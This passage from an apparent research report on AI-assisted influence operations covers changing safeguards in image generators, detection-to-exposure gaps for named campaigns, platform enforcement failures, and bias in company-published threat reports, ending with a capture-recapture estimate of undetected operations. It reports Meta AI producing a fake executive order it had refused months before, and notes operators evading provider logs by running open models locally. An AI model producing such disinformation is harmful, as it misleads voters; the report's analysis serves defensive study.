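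Some safeguards improved during the year while others weakened. By October, ChatGPT responded to the researchers' prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic images. But Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

### How long operations last

Companies rarely disclose when they first noticed an influence operation, so how long it took to detect is usually unknown. A rough substitute is the time between the operation's first known activity and its public exposure, based on the dates companies do disclose.

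| Operation | First known activity | Public exposure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | February 2025 | August 2026 | 18 months |
| Iranian articles | July 2025 | October 2026 | 15 months |
| French agency's news sites | Mid-2025 | September 2026 | Over a year |
| Dark Clark | March 2026 | October 2026 | 7 months |
| The Wire by Acutus | December 2025 | By late April 2026 | Under 4 months |

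The true delay may be shorter if a company banned the operators well before it published, or longer if the operation started before its first known activity. The Iranian campaign was still finding publishers in October 2026, the month it was exposed. The table excludes undiscovered operations, some of which will turn out to have lasted longer than any listed here.

Exposure doesn't always end an operation. OpenAI discovered the Burke Institute by investigating AI-generated social media posts, and banned the accounts used to write them. But the institute's website did not depend on ChatGPT. It stayed online and kept publishing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

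Platforms sometimes leave content up even when it isn't hard to detect. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter from a Brussels research group, reports that France's media regulator issued formal notices to Meta, Telegram and X for failing to block accounts of Russian media and public figures under EU sanctions. The sanctions list names the accounts' owners, so finding them didn't require a classifier. The regulator had already written to the platforms, which either didn't answer or only stopped the accounts from earning money.

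The same newsletter reports figures from Spain's general election of 29 November 2026. A quarter of the false content that a fact-checking alliance debunked made unfounded claims of electoral fraud. In a separate count of nearly 1,200 TikTok videos about the election, one in five made such claims, and these videos surged in the last week. To judge the platforms' defences, we would also need to know what share of this content they removed and how many people had seen it before they removed it.

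Axios reported in August 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with private companies. The cuts probably matter most for the part of an operation that an AI company can't see. Anthropic, for example, relies on outside research and other companies' data to learn what happens to content after it leaves Claude.

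### The operations missing from the record

The disclosed cases are a poor sample of all influence operations. They include only operators who were caught, and the detection methods are better at catching those who make certain mistakes. Dark Clark's operators typed their staffing problems into an American company's chatbot. A more disciplined group would have written its own reports, or run an open model on its own computers, which leaves no logs for a provider to read. One reason the disclosed cases show heavy use of AI for paperwork may be that such use gets operators caught.

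Low engagement is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says it sometimes stops an operation before it can build an audience. In those cases, the small audience shows that the defence worked, but it is little evidence of how persuasive the content would have been. OpenAI's observation that false stories in real news outlets reach further than fake accounts is similarly limited, because it compares only operations the company found.

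AI companies also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind them. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit from appearing vigilant and from showing that misuse of their products had little effect, although OpenAI did publish a case that it placed in Category Five. The reports may still be accurate, but for these reasons evidence from outsiders, such as the Polish and Peruvian news stories, is more valuable than a company's own summary.

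Researchers could estimate the number of undetected operations by comparing independent lists, much as ecologists compare separate catches to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose AI companies find 20 operations in a year and outside investigators find 15, with 5 on both lists. The companies found a third of the operations that the investigators found. If they also found a third of all operations, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 30, so about 30 remain undetected.

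The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every operation is equally easy to find. Neither is true at present. Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with tips from other organisations, and such tips increase the overlap between lists. Operators careful enough to avoid commercial chatbots are probably also harder for outside investigators to find. Both problems would make the estimate too low.
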